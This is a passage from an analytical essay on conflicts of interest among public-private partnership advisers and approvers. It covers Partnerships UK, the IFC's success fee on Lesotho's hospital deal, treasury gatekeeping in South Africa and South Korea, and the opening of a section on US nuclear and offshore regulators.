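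Flight attacked PUK's right to own shares in the projects it worked on. He argued that if PUK planned to invest in the winning bidder, it might favour whichever bidder offered it the best terms, and that as a shareholder it would profit from the high charges it was supposed to negotiate down for its client. He wanted PUK to leave at financial close with a cash payment, like other advisers. The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the ministry, also concluded that PUK should not finance PFI projects directly because of the risk of a conflict of interest, according to the Financial Times' *PFI financing conflict* (2000). Smith accepted that investment by PUK could raise such concerns, but said an equity stake would give the relationship an "enduring basis". In the end, PUK's policy was generally not to take equity in traditional PFI projects.

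A shareholder has reason to care whether a hospital still works in year ten, but also wants the hospital trust to pay more for it. A developer paid a fee when the contract is signed doesn't gain from high charges, but has little financial reason to care about year ten. Critics in 2000 focused on the danger that PUK would favour one bidder over another, and gave much less attention to the possibility that the public body should reject every bid.

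The government needed experienced negotiators. PUK had about 50 professional staff in 2006, many of whom had stayed for more than five years, whereas the government had previously relied on short secondments. On Aquatrine, a set of contracts for the Ministry of Defence's water services, PUK paid for the project's core staff and proposed splitting the work into three regional contracts to attract more competition. A senior official said the procurement "would not have gone ahead in this form" without PUK. The statement is good evidence that PUK made a difference, though it comes from a satisfied client in PUK's own brochure.

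But PUK could supply expertise without a closing fee. According to its website, it generally charged central government departments day rates or fixed fees under standing agreements, and offered development partnerships as one of two options for local authorities. The closing fee was useful mainly to clients who couldn't pay for advice as they received it.

PFI itself drew heavy criticism. *Pressure builds for PFI reform* (The Construction Index, 2011) reported that the chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, had said that year that government treated PFI as the "only game in town" on the basis of inadequate comparisons. This criticism, the audit of tendering and the objections that MPs raised in 2000 do not show that PUK's fee changed a decision, at Barts or anywhere else. It would be hard to find out whether it did, because PUK gave priority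 to projects that were large, complex or the first of their kind, and comparing them with other PFI projects would show little about the fee's effect.

The government had its own reasons to approve deals. In the early years, officials could often keep PFI debt off the public balance sheet. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said in 2025 that it was easy to suspect this had driven PFI's rapid growth. The Treasury had denied it in 2003, saying that almost 60% of PFI projects by value were on the balance sheet. Councils also had an incentive to use PFI, because PFI credits gave them ring-fenced money for PFI projects. These incentives would have remained even if PUK's pay had not depended on signing contracts.

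### After PUK

By 2010 the Treasury had a unit, Infrastructure UK, that provided guidance, scrutiny and support for PPPs. HM Treasury's *Public Private Partnerships* (2010) reports that the unit took over PUK's support team for operating projects and its work on refinancing. As part of the Treasury, Infrastructure UK had no private shareholders seeking a return. The Project Review Group continued, and the Treasury planned to link the group's work more closely to the Treasury's other approvals. The government also abolished PFI credits. From April 2011, a department that wanted to support a council's PFI project had to fund the grant from its own budget and weigh it against other uses of the money.

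Infrastructure UK still combined help for PPPs with scrutiny of them, as does its present-day successor, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which the government set up in 2025. NISTA advises public bodies on private finance and PFI contracts, publishes a list of planned projects for investors and organises reviews of major government projects. The Treasury decides policy and controls the money. Officials from both answered MPs' questions in May 2025 for the Public Accounts Committee's *Government’s use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025). At the same hearing, an infrastructure investor said that only Wales had really used PPPs in the previous five years or so, which left the British system with few new deals to approve.

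In its report that July, the committee found that the Treasury had not identified which financing methods gave value for money for which kinds of infrastructure. It also asked the Treasury and NISTA to improve the project list for investors. In June 2026 NISTA's leaders appeared before a different committee, the Treasury Committee, for its *Work of the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority* (2026). NISTA's deputy chief executive was also its head of project finance.

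## The Lesotho hospital: an adviser with a success fee

Partnerships UK, which collected its fee when contracts were signed, worked for a government that had already done dozens of PFI deals. Lesotho, a country of about two million people surrounded by South Africa, had completed only one PPP, an office building for its health ministry, when it set out to replace its main public hospital. It hired the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the private-sector arm of the World Bank Group, as its adviser.

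The IFC mainly lends to private companies in developing countries and buys shares in them, but it also advises governments. As transaction adviser on a PPP, it studies whether the project is feasible, designs the deal, writes the tender documents and contract, and supports the government through the bidding. It may already have lent to or bought shares in a company that bids. Donors help fund the advice, and Britain gave $5 million to expand the IFC's work on health PPPs.

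The IFC did all of this in Lesotho from 2005, according to the World Bank's *Lesotho Health Network Public-Private Partnership (PPP)* (2016). *Breaking New Ground* (2009), by two IFC investment officers, Coelho and O'Farrell, describes how IFC staff also helped to score the bidders' plans alongside officials from the health and finance ministries.

### From mandate to contract

The old hospital, Queen Elizabeth II in the capital, Maseru, was run-down, and the government was dissatisfied with the results of an expensive refurbishment. The government opened a tender in January 2007. Fourteen companies came to the investors' conference, but only two consortia bid, each led by a South African hospital group. Neither bid met the requirements, so in October 2007 the government asked both for best and final offers. In December it chose the consortium led by Netcare, which became a company called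 Tsepong.

The government and Tsepong signed an 18-year contract on 27 October 2008 and reached financial close on 20 March 2009. Tsepong would build the 425-bed Queen 'Mamohato Memorial Hospital, run it and four clinics, and employ the doctors and nurses, all for an annual fee. Three refurbished clinics opened in May 2010. The hospital opened on 1 October 2011, according to Downs, Montagu and colleagues (2013), in *Health System Innovation in Lesotho*.

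### The reported fee

Oxfam's *A Dangerous Diversion* (2014), a critical report by the development charity, put the IFC's success fee at about $720,000, earned when the government and Tsepong signed. An Oxfam Canada press release, *“Model hospital” for privatized African health care threatens to swamp country’s budget* (2014), gave $723,000. The report's only source for the fee is "information seen by Oxfam", and neither document names the payer. The payer could have been the government, the winning consortium (as at Partnerships UK) or a donor. The accounts by the IFC's own staff and the World Bank don't mention a fee. The IFC publicly disputed Oxfam's cost figures, but Oxfam's reply doesn't mention a dispute over the fee.

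The fee was well under 1% of the project's capital value, which the IFC officers put at over $100 million. The IFC probably had another reason to want the deal signed. In December 2007, ten months before the signing, its director of advisory services was already presenting the project as a new model for sub-Saharan Africa. After that, advising the government to walk away would have embarrassed the IFC even if it had been working for a flat fee.

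### How the terms changed

Mark Hellowell, a health policy researcher at the University of Edinburgh, compared the government's request for final offers with the deal it eventually closed. The figures from Hellowell (2019), in *Are public-private partnerships the future of healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa?*, are in maloti (M), Lesotho's currency, at 2007 prices:

| | Request for final offers, October 2007 | Financial close, March 2009 |
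|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | M500 million | M1,165 million |
| Public share of capital | 80% | 34% |
| Private capital | M100 million | M765 million |
| Annual fee, before tax | M180.4 million (the most the government could afford) | M255.6 million |

The annual fee ended up 42% above the ceiling. Much of the increase in capital cost seems to have come from the government's additions to the project, which included clinics, neurosurgery, a neonatal intensive care unit and scanning equipment. The government negotiated these additions without competitive pressure. Private capital was also expensive. The financial model forecast a 25% annual return for Tsepong's shareholders, while the government's own debt, most of it concessional, cost an average of 0.6% in 2011/12.

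Two other contract terms raised the cost later. The whole fee was linked to inflation, although about 30% of Tsepong's costs were financing costs that inflation doesn't affect. The fee also covered only 20,000 inpatients and 310,000 outpatients a year, and the government had to pay extra for each patient above those caps. Oxfam blames the IFC for the indexation and for not acting when the price rose.

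In July 2009, four months after financial close, the two IFC officers called the project affordable. They wrote that the government would not pay much more than it was spending on the old hospital. That comparison covered only operating costs, but the fee also had to repay the private capital. They also warned that the hospital would very probably reach maximum capacity early in the contract. They saw this as a reason to improve other hospitals quickly, and did not mention the extra charges.

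### Who could have refused

Cabinet had to decide whether to use a PPP, with advice from the finance minister. CABRI's *Financing a New Referral Hospital* (2010), a teaching case from a network of African budget officials, has students take the minister's role in December 2006. They can pay for the hospital from the capital budget, borrow and run it publicly, have a private firm build it for the ministry to run, or hand everything to one operator. The case backdates some of its evidence, so it is a poor guide to what the minister knew. It is more useful on where the advice came from. The World Bank recommended hiring the IFC and advised that a contract shorter than 18 years would not attract good enough bidders.

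The World Bank told Oxfam that it could not have lent the full amount on concessional terms, because Lesotho had too little room left in its lending allocation. Oxfam's informants said that Irish Aid and other donors had offered to match the government's contribution of M400 million, which would have left a gap of about $34 million. Oxfam argues that the government and the IFC should have explored this further. The offer is hard to assess because Oxfam knows of it only through unnamed informants, but a public alternative may have existed.

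The health ministry had to teach itself about PPPs as it went, according to *SADC PPP Case Studies* (2012) by SAIIA, a South African research institute. The IFC had commissioned a Boston University team to study the old hospital. In a draft of its final report, dated eight days before financial close, the team found that Lesotho lacked the expertise to manage the contract in its own interests. It also warned that district health services would suffer increasingly as the new hospital's share of the ministry's recurrent budget approached 40%. But the parties had signed the main contract five months before that draft. The accounts by Oxfam, Hellowell and the IFC's staff mention no second adviser whose job was to challenge the deal.

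Lesotho's finance ministry could have done so, as the treasuries of South Africa and South Korea do, but its officials were helping to choose the bidder. Many of Oxfam's interviewees were concerned that the project had gone ahead without a national PPP policy. Lesotho adopted one in 2017, nine years after the signing. According to the World Bank's *PPP Country Profile* (2023), the policy gives the finance ministry the final say at four stages, from the feasibility study to the signing of the contract. In 2007 the government had a written ceiling on the fee, but the negotiators apparently didn't need consent from anyone outside the project to exceed it.

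### The dispute over cost

Oxfam says that the hospital took 51% of Lesotho's health budget in 2013/14 and cost at least three times as much as the old one would have. The IFC says 35%. The two sides were counting different things:

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 51%, 2013/14 | Oxfam | M714 million, out of an approved health budget of M1.4 billion. Includes the annual fee, patients above the cap, referrals elsewhere, transport, late-payment charges and arrears from the previous year |
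| 44%, 2013/14 | Oxfam | The same, without M100 million for patients above the cap |
| 35% | IFC, as quoted by Oxfam | Share of the health ministry's budget, with no workings, according to Oxfam |
| 34.8%, average for 2012–15 | World Bank | Share of the government's recurrent health budget, from ministry records |
| 28%, 2006/07 | Oxfam | The old hospital alone |
| 38.5%, 2006/07 | Study commissioned by the IFC | The old hospital plus referrals, clinics, laboratories and blood services |

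Hellowell's figures help to explain the gap. In 2013/14 Tsepong invoiced the government for M575 million, about 41% of the M1.4 billion budget, and the government paid M464 million, about 33%. The 35% is therefore close to what the government paid, while Oxfam's 51% also includes unpaid bills and costs from the year before. Oxfam also divided by the approved budget. Dividing by the ministry's projected spending of M1.6 billion would have given 45%.

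Oxfam got its "three times" figure by comparing the PPP's cost with the old hospital's 2006/07 spending, adjusted to 2013/14. The PPP cost 3 to 4.6 times as much. An IFC-commissioned study had found that it cost two to three times as much in 2012/13. Oxfam's ratio is partly inflated because the PPP's cost includes clinics and referrals, but the old hospital's figure doesn't. The new hospital also treated more patients and offered services that Lesotho hadn't had before, as Netcare pointed out in IOL's *Netcare denies Lesotho venture drains budget*.

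The cost per patient depends just as much on what is included. The World Bank says it fell by 22%. Using the same study, Oxfam calculates that it rose by 23%, and fell only if taxes and capital costs are left out. Leaving out capital makes some sense, since any new hospital would have needed it. But the project's promoters had promised a better hospital for the same annual cost as the old one, and that annual cost included capital repayments. Judged against that promise, Oxfam has the stronger argument, even if 51% overstates what the government was paying.

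The bills kept rising, and by 2015/16 Tsepong was invoicing M642 million a year against a forecast of M432 million. The government paid M439 million that year, which included nothing for patients above the cap. Late payments brought interest charges, and Tsepong defaulted several times on its own loans and passed the penalties on to the government.

### Better care and an early end

The same Boston University research that produced the cost comparison found large improvements in care between 2007 and 2012. The overall death rate fell by 41% compared with the old hospital, deaths from childhood pneumonia by 65% and stillbirths by 22%. About 70% of babies with extremely low birth weight survived, where previously almost none had. In 2013 a regional accreditation body scored the hospital 94%, above the 80% pass mark.

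But Oxfam points out that the study also found higher death rates among medical-ward patients, up by about 40%, and among women on the surgical wards. A before-and-after comparison can't separate better treatment from a change in who comes to the hospital. Boston University's *Public–Private Partnership Improves Health Care in Lesotho* (2015) describes a journal article by the university's team that also reported better services and patient outcomes.

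Hellowell accepts that the quality of care was high but doubts that the contract's payment terms produced it. The health ministry could cut the fee for poor performance, but it had too few staff to monitor the hospital and didn't impose the penalties. In 2015 two full-time employees managed all of the ministry's outsourced services, which took 52% of the health budget. Hellowell gives more credit to accreditation, because Tsepong could lose the contract if it failed accreditation.

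The IFC stepped in again to help with this problem. In April 2013 it approved a $780,994 project to help the government recruit contract managers, handle disputes with Tsepong and hire a public relations firm, according to its *Summary of Advisory Services Project Information* (2013). The contract should have run until 2026, but the partnership ended early and Netcare handed the hospital's management back to the government. By 2024 researchers were drawing lessons from the partnership's collapse in *Learning from the End of the Public-Private Partnership*.

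### Whether the fee mattered

If Oxfam's information is right, the government's main adviser, the IFC, gained from the contract being signed and had no similar payment at stake in whether Lesotho could afford it in year five. That is a flaw in the arrangement, whatever the IFC's staff advised. It doesn't follow that the fee produced the terms. The government asked for the extra services, only two consortia bid, and the World Bank favoured a PPP before the IFC had a fee to earn. Hellowell notes that the government could also keep much of the capital cost off its books, as with PFI. The price might have risen just as much with an adviser paid a day rate.

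The advice the IFC gave when the price passed M180.4 million would be better evidence. If the IFC told ministers in writing to reduce or stop the project, the fee probably did little harm.

### The IFC's conflict-of-interest procedure

The IFC has had an office for conflicts of interest since 2000, so one existed throughout the Lesotho deal. The IFC's *Facilitating Multiple Roles* (2018), a booklet that summarises its later procedure, covers conflicts between the IFC's roles, overlaps with other parts of the World Bank Group, staff who sit on the boards of client companies, and staff's personal interests. It also has rules on insider trading.

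Its example closest to Lesotho is a government that asks for advice on a PPP when the IFC has a financial interest in one of the bidders. The IFC accepts that this may be an actual conflict, because the adviser is supposed to use its judgement in the government's interest. It may respond by giving the advisory and investment teams separate managers, restricting what information each can see, and telling the government early and getting its consent. In a harder case, where a government asks what tariff to pay a power company that the IFC has lent to, the IFC declines the work because repayment of its loan depends on the answer.

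Department directors are responsible for handling conflicts. The conflicts office advises them, and sensitive cases go to the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and senior management, all of whom work for the IFC. The client can protect itself by refusing consent, but this protection is weaker for a government with no other adviser.

None of this clearly applies to the Lesotho fee. CABRI doesn't name the IFC among Tsepong's shareholders and lenders, so there was no investment to separate from the advice. The World Bank recommended the IFC and later gave $6.25 million to support the clinics, but according to the booklet, overlaps between the Bank and the IFC generally create only the perception of a conflict.

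The booklet doesn't mention success fees. By its reasoning they should probably count as conflicts of interest, since a fee that depends on signing gives the adviser a financial interest in the client's decision, much as a stake in a bidder does. Separate teams would not help, because the team giving the advice also earns the fee. The IFC would have to disclose the fee and who pays it, change how it charges, or pay someone else to advise on whether to sign. The booklet doesn't explain how the IFC charges governments, and the project summary for its later work in Lesotho gives a budget but no fee, so neither shows whether the IFC still uses success fees.

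## Treasury gatekeepers in South Africa and South Korea

South Africa's finance ministry, the National Treasury, had the power to refuse PPP contracts eight years before neighbouring Lesotho signed its hospital contract. South Korea's budget ministry took control of the checks on large public projects in 1999. In both countries, the ministries that wanted the projects had also been judging them, and budget officials stepped in after this went wrong.

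### The prison contract

South Africa tightened its budget rules in the late 1990s, holding departments to three-year spending plans and formal limits. Some departments saw PPPs as a way around the limits.

The World Bank's *Public-Private Partnership Units* (2007), which compares eight units, traces South Africa's to a single deal. The Ministry of Public Works planned a 30-year contract for a private firm to build and run two prisons. The Treasury found out, asked to review the contract, and concluded that the prisons were better value than a public alternative but that the ministry might not be able to afford them. According to the World Bank, the Treasury stopped the contract and then worried that investors would expect more arbitrary interventions. It therefore wrote rules for all PPPs, known as Regulation 16, and in 2000 set up a PPP unit to apply them.

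This account is probably too simple. *Public-Private Partnerships in South Africa* (Prussing and Correia, 2016) reports that the government signed 25-year contracts in 2000 for two private prisons, at Bloemfontein and Louis Trichardt. The World Bank's own study counts two prisons among the eight PPP deals that closed before the unit existed. The Treasury may have held up the original plan and then let a different version through, but neither source explains how the accounts fit together.

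The two prisons show what the Treasury wanted to avoid. The government first invited bids for 11 prisons, then cut the number to two because it had underestimated the cost. In 2002 a Treasury review found that nobody had done a feasibility study, since the PPP rules didn't exist when officials planned the prisons. Officials had copied the specifications from British prisons, which had much higher standards than South African ones. High interest rates and generous returns to shareholders raised the cost further. Together the prisons hold about 6,000 people, under 4% of the country's prisoners at the time, but one forecast was that they would take roughly 5% of the prison department's budget until at least 2026. A team hired to find savings reported in 2006 that it was impossible to change the contracts.

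### Three tests and four approvals

Under Regulation 16, a PPP has to pass three tests:

1. Affordability: the public institution can meet its payments from its own budget for the whole contract.
2. Risk transfer: the private firm takes on substantial technical, operational and financial risk.
3. Value for money: the PPP costs less over its life than public provision would, once the cost of bearing the risks is counted.

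The Treasury's verdict on the prisons shows why affordability needs its own test. A project can be cheaper than the public alternative and still cost more than the department has. The result of the value-for-money test also depends on which alternative officials choose. Prussing and Correia found that the prisons' cost per inmate compared well with that of private prisons in Britain but badly with that of South Africa's public prisons. A PPP may look cheap next to a public prison built to the same high specification, even if the country can't afford that specification in either a public or a private prison.

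The institution needs the Treasury's approval four times. Since June 2025, smaller projects have needed it only twice:

| Approval | When the institution applies | Smaller projects since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I | After the feasibility study | Treasury decides |
| IIA | After drafting the bid documents, including the contract | PPP unit advises, institution decides |
| IIB | After evaluating the bids, before appointing the preferred bidder | PPP unit advises, institution decides |
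| III | After negotiations, before signing | Treasury decides |

The World Bank's guide says that several decision points let governments cancel weak projects before they use up too many resources or become hard to stop. Approval before signing matters because nobody knows the final cost until negotiations end. Under rules like South Africa's, Lesotho's health ministry would have had to go back to the finance ministry with the hospital's higher fee before signing.

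The Treasury must also approve material changes to a contract after signing. The institution judges whether a change is material, but it must tell the Treasury about changes it considers immaterial too.

### Advice and approval in one unit

Departments had little experience of PPPs, so the Treasury's unit helped them as well as checking their work. By 2007 it was a full member of each transaction's steering committee, and it had sometimes suggested projects to departments and helped them renegotiate contracts. The Treasury's approvals also went through the unit, so departments knew it was in their interest to involve it as early as possible.

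This arrangement lets an approver fix a weak proposal early, when changes are easier to make. But by the time a project comes up for approval, the unit has often helped shape it, and a refusal would cast doubt on the unit's own advice. Even an official on a flat salary, with no success fee, may find it hard to reject a plan after working on it for two years.

The PPP unit's advisory staff later moved into the Government Technical Advisory Centre (GTAC), which the World Bank's *PPP Unit South Africa* describes as a National Treasury agency that supports public finance management. The Treasury kept the power to approve.

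### The 2025 changes to Regulation 16

The National Treasury's *Amendments to Treasury Regulations under Public Finance Management Act, 1999* (2025) wrote this division into the rules from 1 June 2025. GTAC's team, which the amendments call the PPP Advisory Unit, advises public institutions on registering a project, on feasibility and on every stage of procurement. For the Treasury, it writes a report with technical recommendations on every application for approval. It also reports to the Treasury on the risks of each project that has passed the first approval and, before the final approval, on the payments and contingent liabilities the project would create.

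The National Treasury (2025) said that the changes clearly separate the advisory function from the regulatory one. They do separate advice from the final decision, because the unit recommends and the Treasury decides. But the Treasury still gets much of its information from the unit, which also advises the applicant. If a provincial health department wants a hospital built as a PPP, for example, the unit advises the department on its feasibility study and then reports to the Treasury on whether the study is good enough. If the Treasury has few PPP specialists of its own, it will find it hard to disagree with the unit.

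The Treasury could reduce this problem by having different people write the two kinds of advice. The amendments don't require this, but they appear to allow it, since they let the Treasury delegate the unit's work to someone else.

The statement gives the unit another purpose, to support institutions and "fast track the conclusion of PPP projects to reach financial close". Speed isn't among the duties listed in the regulation, although the minister can add to them. If managers take the statement seriously, the unit's standing will depend partly on how quickly deals close, which would make it a promoter as well as an adviser to the approver. Speed is also much easier to measure than the quality of a report to the Treasury, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about divided effort applies here.

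Smaller projects skip approvals IIA and IIB. The institution must still send its bid documents and its evaluation of the bids to the unit, and its most senior official must consider the unit's recommendations before appointing anyone. The unit must consult the Treasury before making those recommendations, but the institution can reject them. Whether a project qualifies for this lighter treatment depends on the institution's own estimate of its lifetime cost, made when it applies for the first approval. If a project is slightly over the limit, officials have a reason to estimate low. The Treasury can still refuse at the end, but only after the institution has chosen a bidder and finished negotiating, so a refusal then wastes far more work than an earlier one would.

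The amendments also make it harder for an institution to withdraw from a project. Once it has the first approval, it must go on to procurement and explain any delay to the Treasury. It may abandon or suspend a procurement only after consulting the Treasury and submitting a report that justifies the decision. This protects bidders, who can spend heavily on tenders that are later abandoned. But an institution with growing doubts must justify stopping, which works against the purpose of having several approvals.

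### More promoters

The 2025 changes also give other parties a larger role in bringing projects forward. National departments may set up their own units to support PPPs in the sectors they are responsible for. Private firms may propose projects. If an institution takes up a proposal, it hires a transaction adviser to examine it, but the firm pays for the adviser through a review fee.

If the project goes to tender and the firm submits a valid bid but loses, it can recover some of the cost of the feasibility work, ultimately from the winning bidder. The firm gets this money only if the project reaches financial close, which makes the payment close to a success fee. The arrangement is fairly harmless because the firm clearly has no role in approving the project.

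In February 2024, the Treasury also announced plans for an agency to coordinate the preparation of large PPPs and attract private finance (Parker, 2024, *New infrastructure finance, implementation support agency to be established to support PPPs*). If such an agency took over preparing deals, GTAC's unit could spend more of its time advising the Treasury.

### South Korea's preliminary feasibility study

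In the mid-1990s, South Korean ministries and local governments carried out the feasibility studies for their own projects. They had a strong incentive to build as many as possible, and politicians pressured them. According to the Global Infrastructure Hub's *Project Preparation in the Republic of Korea*, written with a specialist from the Korea Development Institute (KDI), the ministries and local governments judged 32 of 33 projects feasible between 1994 and 1998. Many projects went over budget, which suggests the studies had underestimated costs.

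The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 cut South Korea's income per head from about $13,000 to $8,000, and the government looked for ways to waste less money. In 1999 it introduced the preliminary feasibility study for projects costing at least 50 billion won, or roughly $44 million. It put the budget ministry in charge of the study and had a new centre at KDI, a state research institute, carry it out. The centre is now called the Public and Private Infrastructure Investment Management Center (PIMAC).

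From 1999 to 2017, the centre completed 767 of these studies and found 63.3% of the projects feasible, compared with 97% in the years before. The earlier figure covers only 33 projects, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each of those projects had had a 63.3% chance of passing, the probability of 32 or more passing would have been under one in 100,000.

The comparison may understate the change. Once ministries knew that outsiders would check their figures, they probably dropped some weak projects before submitting them, which would have raised the later pass rate. But the reform changed both the people doing the studies and the method, so the new assessors may not account for all of the change. The figures also don't show how many of the about 280 rejected projects would have been worth building.

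PIMAC's own estimate is that the studies saved the government 173 trillion won between 1999 and 2023. The figure probably counts the budgets of rejected projects, and if so, it leaves out any benefits those projects would have brought.

PIMAC also reassesses whether a project is still feasible if its total cost rises by more than 20% during implementation. It had done 340 of these reassessments by 2023. This should make ministries less tempted to get projects approved on low estimates, and South Africa could adopt a similar check for projects that fall just under its new limit.

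### How governments got round the study

South Korea's preliminary feasibility study is advisory, and the government and the National Assembly still decide what to fund. Lee (2014), in *The Impact of the Korean Preliminary Feasibility Study on Budgetary Decisions*, found that about 30% of the projects the study had not recommended received a budget anyway, but still concluded that the results influenced budget decisions. The thesis also reports that finance officials, analysts and spending bodies all took sides, with some pushing projects forward and others trying to block them. Moving the study out of the ministries therefore didn't make it entirely neutral.

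Governments could also skip the study. *A victim of its own success*, a 2023 column by Suh, an editorial writer at the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper, describes how administrations of both left and right have done so. In 2009, President Lee Myung-bak's government changed the rules to exempt projects that prevented natural disasters or promoted balanced regional development. It then classed Lee's main campaign promise, a 22 trillion won restoration of four rivers, as disaster prevention.

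President Moon Jae-in's government used exemptions more than any other. In January 2019 its finance minister announced a list of projects that would not need the study, and over Moon's whole term 149 projects worth 120 trillion won avoided it. Suh puts the total at 61 trillion won under Lee and 25 trillion under his successor, Park Geun-hye. Together the three totals come to 206 trillion won, more than PIMAC's own estimate of what the studies saved in 25 years. The projects exempted under Moon included a 4.66 trillion won railway between Gimcheon and Geoje, the first campaign promise of a provincial governor close to him. Some of the exempted projects may well have been good.

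PIMAC still reviews the scale and cost of exempted projects and whether there is a more efficient way to do them. It had completed 148 of these reviews by 2023. The reviews can make a project cheaper, but they start after the government has decided to build it.

### Changing the pass mark

The Moon government also changed the criteria. PIMAC's evaluators judge a project on its economic costs and benefits, its fit with government policy and its contribution to balanced regional development. They weight each criterion within set ranges, so a project whose costs exceed its benefits can still pass. In 2006 the regional criterion counted for 15% to 25% of the score, and that range rose over the following years. From 2019, only projects outside the Seoul region could earn extra points on the regional criterion.

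According to Suh, the changes raised the pass rate for infrastructure projects outside the capital region from 52% to 89%. If this is right, the share of these projects failing the study fell from about half to about one in nine. Suh doesn't give the number of projects or the years behind the percentages, and argues in the column for a stronger study, so the figures need some caution.

There is a reasonable case for the regional criterion. Cost-benefit analysis favours places that already have many people and high incomes, because a new railway there will carry more passengers. Without a correction, money would keep going to the Seoul area. A government that wants to help poorer regions can legitimately change the criteria, and South Korea's did so openly. But changing the criteria also lets a government get the answers it wants from an independent assessor without overruling it. The promoter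 and approver remain formally separate, but the promoter's side decides what counts as a pass.

The next government, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted fewer studies. In 2022, the finance ministry announced faster reviews and a plan to double the cost threshold for infrastructure and research projects to 100 billion won. A parliamentary subcommittee had approved the higher threshold by April 2023, a year before a general election. The finance ministry said people need not worry about wasteful building, because the higher threshold would not cover projects such as new provincial government offices. Suh expected other ministries to welcome the changes, since the finance ministry would interfere less in their projects.

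The government must report the study's results to the National Assembly and publish them, which makes it awkward to build a project that has failed. An exemption avoids that embarrassment but is itself public, which is how Suh could add up what each president had exempted. It isn't clear that this publicity restrained anyone, since politicians of both main parties want projects in their constituencies.

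### PIMAC's work on PPPs

For several years, PPPs did not have to go through the preliminary study. South Korea passed a PPP law in 1994, and in 1998 it began to guarantee part of the revenue of private operators. Investors rushed in, and by 2005 PPPs made up 15.8% of infrastructure investment. The only check was a brief review by the Private Infrastructure Investment Center of Korea (PICKO), an agency whose main job was to help PPPs happen. Some studies greatly overestimated demand, and because of the guarantee the government had to cover much of the revenue shortfall.

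In 2005 the South Korean government required a rigorous feasibility study for PPPs, overseen by the budget ministry. It also merged PICKO with the centre at KDI to form PIMAC, which took on PICKO's work of promoting PPPs as well as the centre's work as gatekeeper. The revenue guarantees ended in 2009. PIMAC describes itself as a gatekeeper, but it also gives technical support to the authorities carrying out PPPs and helps the government revise its annual PPP plan. PIMAC and its predecessors completed 790 PPP assessments between 1999 and 2023.

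GTAC's unit has a similar mix of duties, but PIMAC belongs to a research institute, whose reputation depends on more than the number of PPPs signed. PIMAC also assesses many ordinary public projects, so it would still have plenty to do if the government stopped using PPPs.

Some critics complained that the PPP process had become too strict and slow, and the government has since allowed several other agencies to evaluate PPP plans. This could shorten the queue, but it could also weaken the check if the ministry proposing a project can pick its evaluator, as Gujarat's plants picked their auditors.

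### Whether gatekeepers should also help

The World Bank's 2007 study gives some support to combining help with control. It rated each country's PPP programme and looked at what its unit did:

| Unit | Role | PPP programme |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Gave advice that ministries could ignore | Little success |
| Jamaica | Led most deals, without real authority | Little success |
| Philippines | Helped with deals, but couldn't approve or refuse them | Some success |
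| Portugal | Assessed projects for the finance ministry | Much success |
| South Africa | Advised departments and vetted projects for the Treasury | Much success |
| South Korea | Assessed, assisted and promoted projects | Much success |
| United Kingdom | Helped to run deals and promoted PPPs | Much success |
| Victoria, Australia | Approved projects at several stages and promoted PPPs | Much success |

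The World Bank concluded that PPP units with executive power tend to do better than purely advisory ones, and that in parliamentary systems they work best inside a finance ministry. In Bangladesh, some observers suspected that ministries sent the unit only their least attractive projects. Portugal's unit could only make recommendations, yet its programme got the top rating, probably because the finance ministry received those recommendations and could act on them. This explanation also fits South Korea, where PIMAC advises the ministry that controls the money.

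The study also warns that a unit that can stop projects, but has no duty to promote and assist good ones, may use its veto without adding value. Among the successful programmes, South Africa's came closest to this. The World Bank credited the South African unit with technical assistance, quality control and policy work, but not with promotion, and described it as a fine filter that had produced fewer infrastructure deals than the government expected.

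Critics of the South African unit can point out that it closed 13 deals in about seven years, and that the 12 for which the World Bank gives values were worth only about $300 million in total. It seems to have completed no deals between April 2004 and February 2007, when the deal for a rail link between Pretoria, Johannesburg and the airport closed. The Treasury's decision in 2025 to exempt smaller projects from two approvals suggests that it accepts part of the criticism.

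The small number of signed deals is weak evidence that the unit blocked good projects. Only eight PPPs closed before the unit existed, so the number didn't fall after the Treasury took control. Public bodies also had other ways to bring in private money, and the national roads agency signed toll road concessions from 1997 without the unit. Departments may have proposed few PPPs because they lacked the skills, or because ordinary budget funding was easier. A count of signed deals doesn't show whether these were the reasons or whether the unit wrongly refused projects.

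The World Bank's ratings have a related weakness, because its team scored programmes partly on total PPP activity, which favours units that close deals over units that rightly refuse them. The team also relied on anecdotes about bad contracts and adjusted its scores for each country's circumstances. With eight cases and no estimate of what would have happened without a unit, the study can't show that promotion duties made programmes better. South Korea's experience before 2005 suggests the opposite, because the agency that reviewed PPPs then also had a duty to promote them, and it let through projects with badly inflated forecasts.

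A gatekeeper can have a duty to help departments improve their proposals without a duty to increase the number of PPPs. It could tell a department that its traffic forecast is too high, or that a road would be cheaper as an ordinary public contract, and count that as useful work even if no PPP follows. The World Bank's phrase "promote and facilitate" covers both duties, as does the 2025 description of GTAC's unit.

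South Korea has a better chance than South Africa of finding out how often its gatekeeper was wrong. If the government kept funding some of the projects that failed the study, as Lee found, researchers could check whether those roads and railways attracted the traffic their promoters had forecast. These projects would not be a random sample of the failures, since they presumably had the strongest political backing, but they would give some direct evidence of wrong refusals.

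## Splitting regulators from promoters: nuclear power and offshore oil in the United States

South Africa and South Korea put the checks on large projects inside the ministries that control the money. The United States has instead tried breaking up agencies. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency that both developed and licensed nuclear power. In 2010 and 2011 the Interior Department split up the agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs. Critics blamed both agencies' failures on a dual mandate, a legal duty to both promote and control the same activity. But by late 2026 the Interior Department had put most of its offshore agency back together, and the nuclear regulator was rewriting its rules under a presidential order to license reactors faster.

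### The Atomic Energy Commission's two duties

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme, which then mainly meant weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC two more jobs: encouraging a commercial industry and protecting the public from its hazards. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials hurried to develop nuclear power because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build power reactors first, and a shortage of electricity had little to do with it.

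The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did research for companies that agreed to build reactors, subsidised some of the companies' own research, and waived their fuel charges for seven years. It also decided whether each reactor was safe enough. Its staff reviewed the application, a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed it separately, and the five commissioners had the final say.

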